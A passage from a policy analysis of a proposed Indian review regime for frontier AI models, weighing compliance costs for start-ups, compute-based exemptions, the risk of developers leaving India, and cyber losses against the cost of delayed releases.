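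A list of delays also exaggerates the typical effect, because journalists rarely report that a product launched on time. A proper estimate would require comparing every major launch across several markets, including those that weren't delayed. MeitY could commission this work cheaply before it sets a review period.

### Who pays for a review

A foreign developer would need staff to prepare documents, answer questions and give testers secure access. No reliable public figure exists for the total cost. Running the model is probably a small part of that cost, judging by the British institute's cyber tests. A developer might lose little from a month's delay, because most Indian customers would keep paying for the previous version while they waited.

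Paperwork is a heavier burden for an Indian start-up that trains a small model. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that meeting the rules for a high-risk system would cost about €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are roughly 5–9% of the €170,000 it assumed such a system would cost. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system could need another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. These estimates concern uses such as hiring software, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of reviewing a general-purpose model.

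The larger figure is about ₹2 crore to ₹4 crore. A developer that spends billions of dollars would hardly notice it, but even ₹2 crore is a fifth of the budget of a start-up that spends ₹10 crore a year. Indian salaries might lower the cost, though specialist lawyers and testers are expensive in India too.

A firm that builds on someone else's model might file nothing and still bear much of the cost of a delayed release. Suppose a company in Bengaluru sells a coding assistant that runs on an American model. If a competitor in Singapore gets the next version a month earlier, the Bengaluru company could permanently lose customers. An exemption from paperwork would not prevent this, so such start-ups have more to gain from a short review, or from early access for Indian testers, than from a long list of exemptions.

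The same company could also benefit from the review. Its bank customers will ask whether the underlying model is safe, and it has no way to find out for itself. A government test report would save it from answering the same questions for each customer, if the report named the exact version of the model.

### What a capability exemption would protect

Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²² calculations. That is less than 0.4% of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If Indian law presumed that models this far below the threshold were exempt, a start-up building one would not have to test it to prove that it is weak.

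The exemption is less secure for a start-up that adapts a powerful open-weight model. The adaptation may take only a few days on rented chips, but the result could have nearly all the original's abilities. If the law counted only the start-up's own computation, a company could release a dangerous model under the exemption by modifying someone else's. Counting the computation behind the original as well would prevent this, but a firm improving a Chinese model's Gujarati could then face the same duties as the laboratory that built it.

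The Commission's guidance treats a company that modifies a model as its new provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few start-ups would reach that level. But removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power, so India should also consider what the modification does. It could exempt a start-up that adds a language, for example, but not one that removes protections against the model's use in hacking.

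The threshold would also have to change over time. As models improve, small companies would cross a fixed threshold while still far behind the frontier. Raising it for that reason alone would be a mistake, because an attack on a power grid is no less harmful when many models can help with it. Officials should raise it only when defences have improved enough, or when reviewing one more model that can help with such an attack would add little protection.

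Even a good exemption won't free start-ups from their customers' demands. A bank that follows the RBI's guidance will still ask a small supplier for documents and audit rights. The cost of meeting these requests exists already and would remain even if Parliament never passed an AI law.

Ganesh Gopalan, chief executive of the Indian AI company Gnani.ai, told PTI that global frontier models should face the same rules as Indian ones because the companies compete for the same customers. A capability threshold would formally meet this demand, but it would mostly affect American developers, and the US government might object. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. India can answer that an Indian model with the same abilities would face the same review, but that might not satisfy the US government.

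### Whether developers would leave India

Developers have good reasons to stay in a country as large as India. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users there. But OpenAI had begun offering Indians a free year of its cheapest paid plan only a few months earlier, which suggests that many of these users were not yet paying. A developer might therefore accept a simple test to protect its future business in India, but refuse a costly licence.

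In Europe, companies have usually delayed a product and then complied. OpenAI brought ChatGPT back to Italy after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. Kumar argues in his column that the size of the EU market encourages developers worldwide to take its rules into account. India has more people but much less spending power, so it should not assume it could impose the same demands.

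A company could also move out of the government's reach while keeping its Indian customers. When CERT-In ordered VPN providers to keep customer records in 2022, several large ones, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their servers from India and continued to serve Indians through servers abroad. This left officials with less control than they had before the rule.

A frontier developer would find this harder to copy. Banks and technology companies want contracts, support and a supplier that obeys Indian law. Anthropic and OpenAI also want to sell to the Indian government. A small developer with no Indian customers could still ignore a review notice. So the review would probably work best on the companies with the most to lose in India, which include most of those with the strongest models.

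Velamakanni told PTI that India should use its international role to prevent the worst outcomes while preserving access to frontier models for citizens of India and other developing countries. These aims can conflict, but a review with a fixed deadline gives developers much less reason to keep their models out of India than an open-ended one.

### Cyber losses and the cost of delay

India's home ministry told Parliament in July 2025 that cyber fraud had cost people ₹22,845 crore in 2024, about three times the 2023 figure. IBM's 2025 survey put the average cost of a data breach at an Indian organisation at ₹22 crore. Law School Policy Review cites more than 2,000 cyberattacks a week on Indian organisations in 2025, but most attacks fail.

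None of these figures shows how much a review of frontier models would save. Much of the fraud involved tricking people into sending money, and a criminal can write a convincing message with a weak model or none. The official totals also do not separate out losses that happened because an attacker had the newest AI.

In 2025 hackers stopped production for about five weeks at Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker owned by India's Tata Motors. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, or roughly ₹22,000 crore at the time. There is no public evidence that the attackers needed a frontier model. But a testing laboratory that cost ₹800 crore a year would pay for itself if it had about a 4% chance each year of preventing one loss of that size.

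The comparison must also include the cost of delay, which no one has measured for India. Suppose, for illustration, that always having the newest models instead of the previous ones is worth ₹10,000 crore a year to Indian users. If a 30-day review leaves them one version behind half the time, the delay costs ₹5,000 crore a year. To cover that cost, the review would have to prevent an attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover about every four years. If early access left users behind only a sixth of the time, preventing one such attack every 13 years would be enough.

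The assumed benefit could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the result should not settle the argument. Which part of the review prevents the attack matters more. A delay in India does not stop attackers abroad, so most of the benefit would probably come from testing the model and warning hospitals what it can do, neither of which requires a delay. Delaying a release would help most if the developer used the time to fix a safeguard for users in other countries too.

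The government could start collecting the missing figures without a new law. CERT-In could ask organisations that report a serious incident what it cost them, whether the attackers appeared to use AI and, if so, which model. Many victims won't know, but even partial answers would be more useful to Parliament than a general fraud total when it decides whether a 30-day delay is justified.
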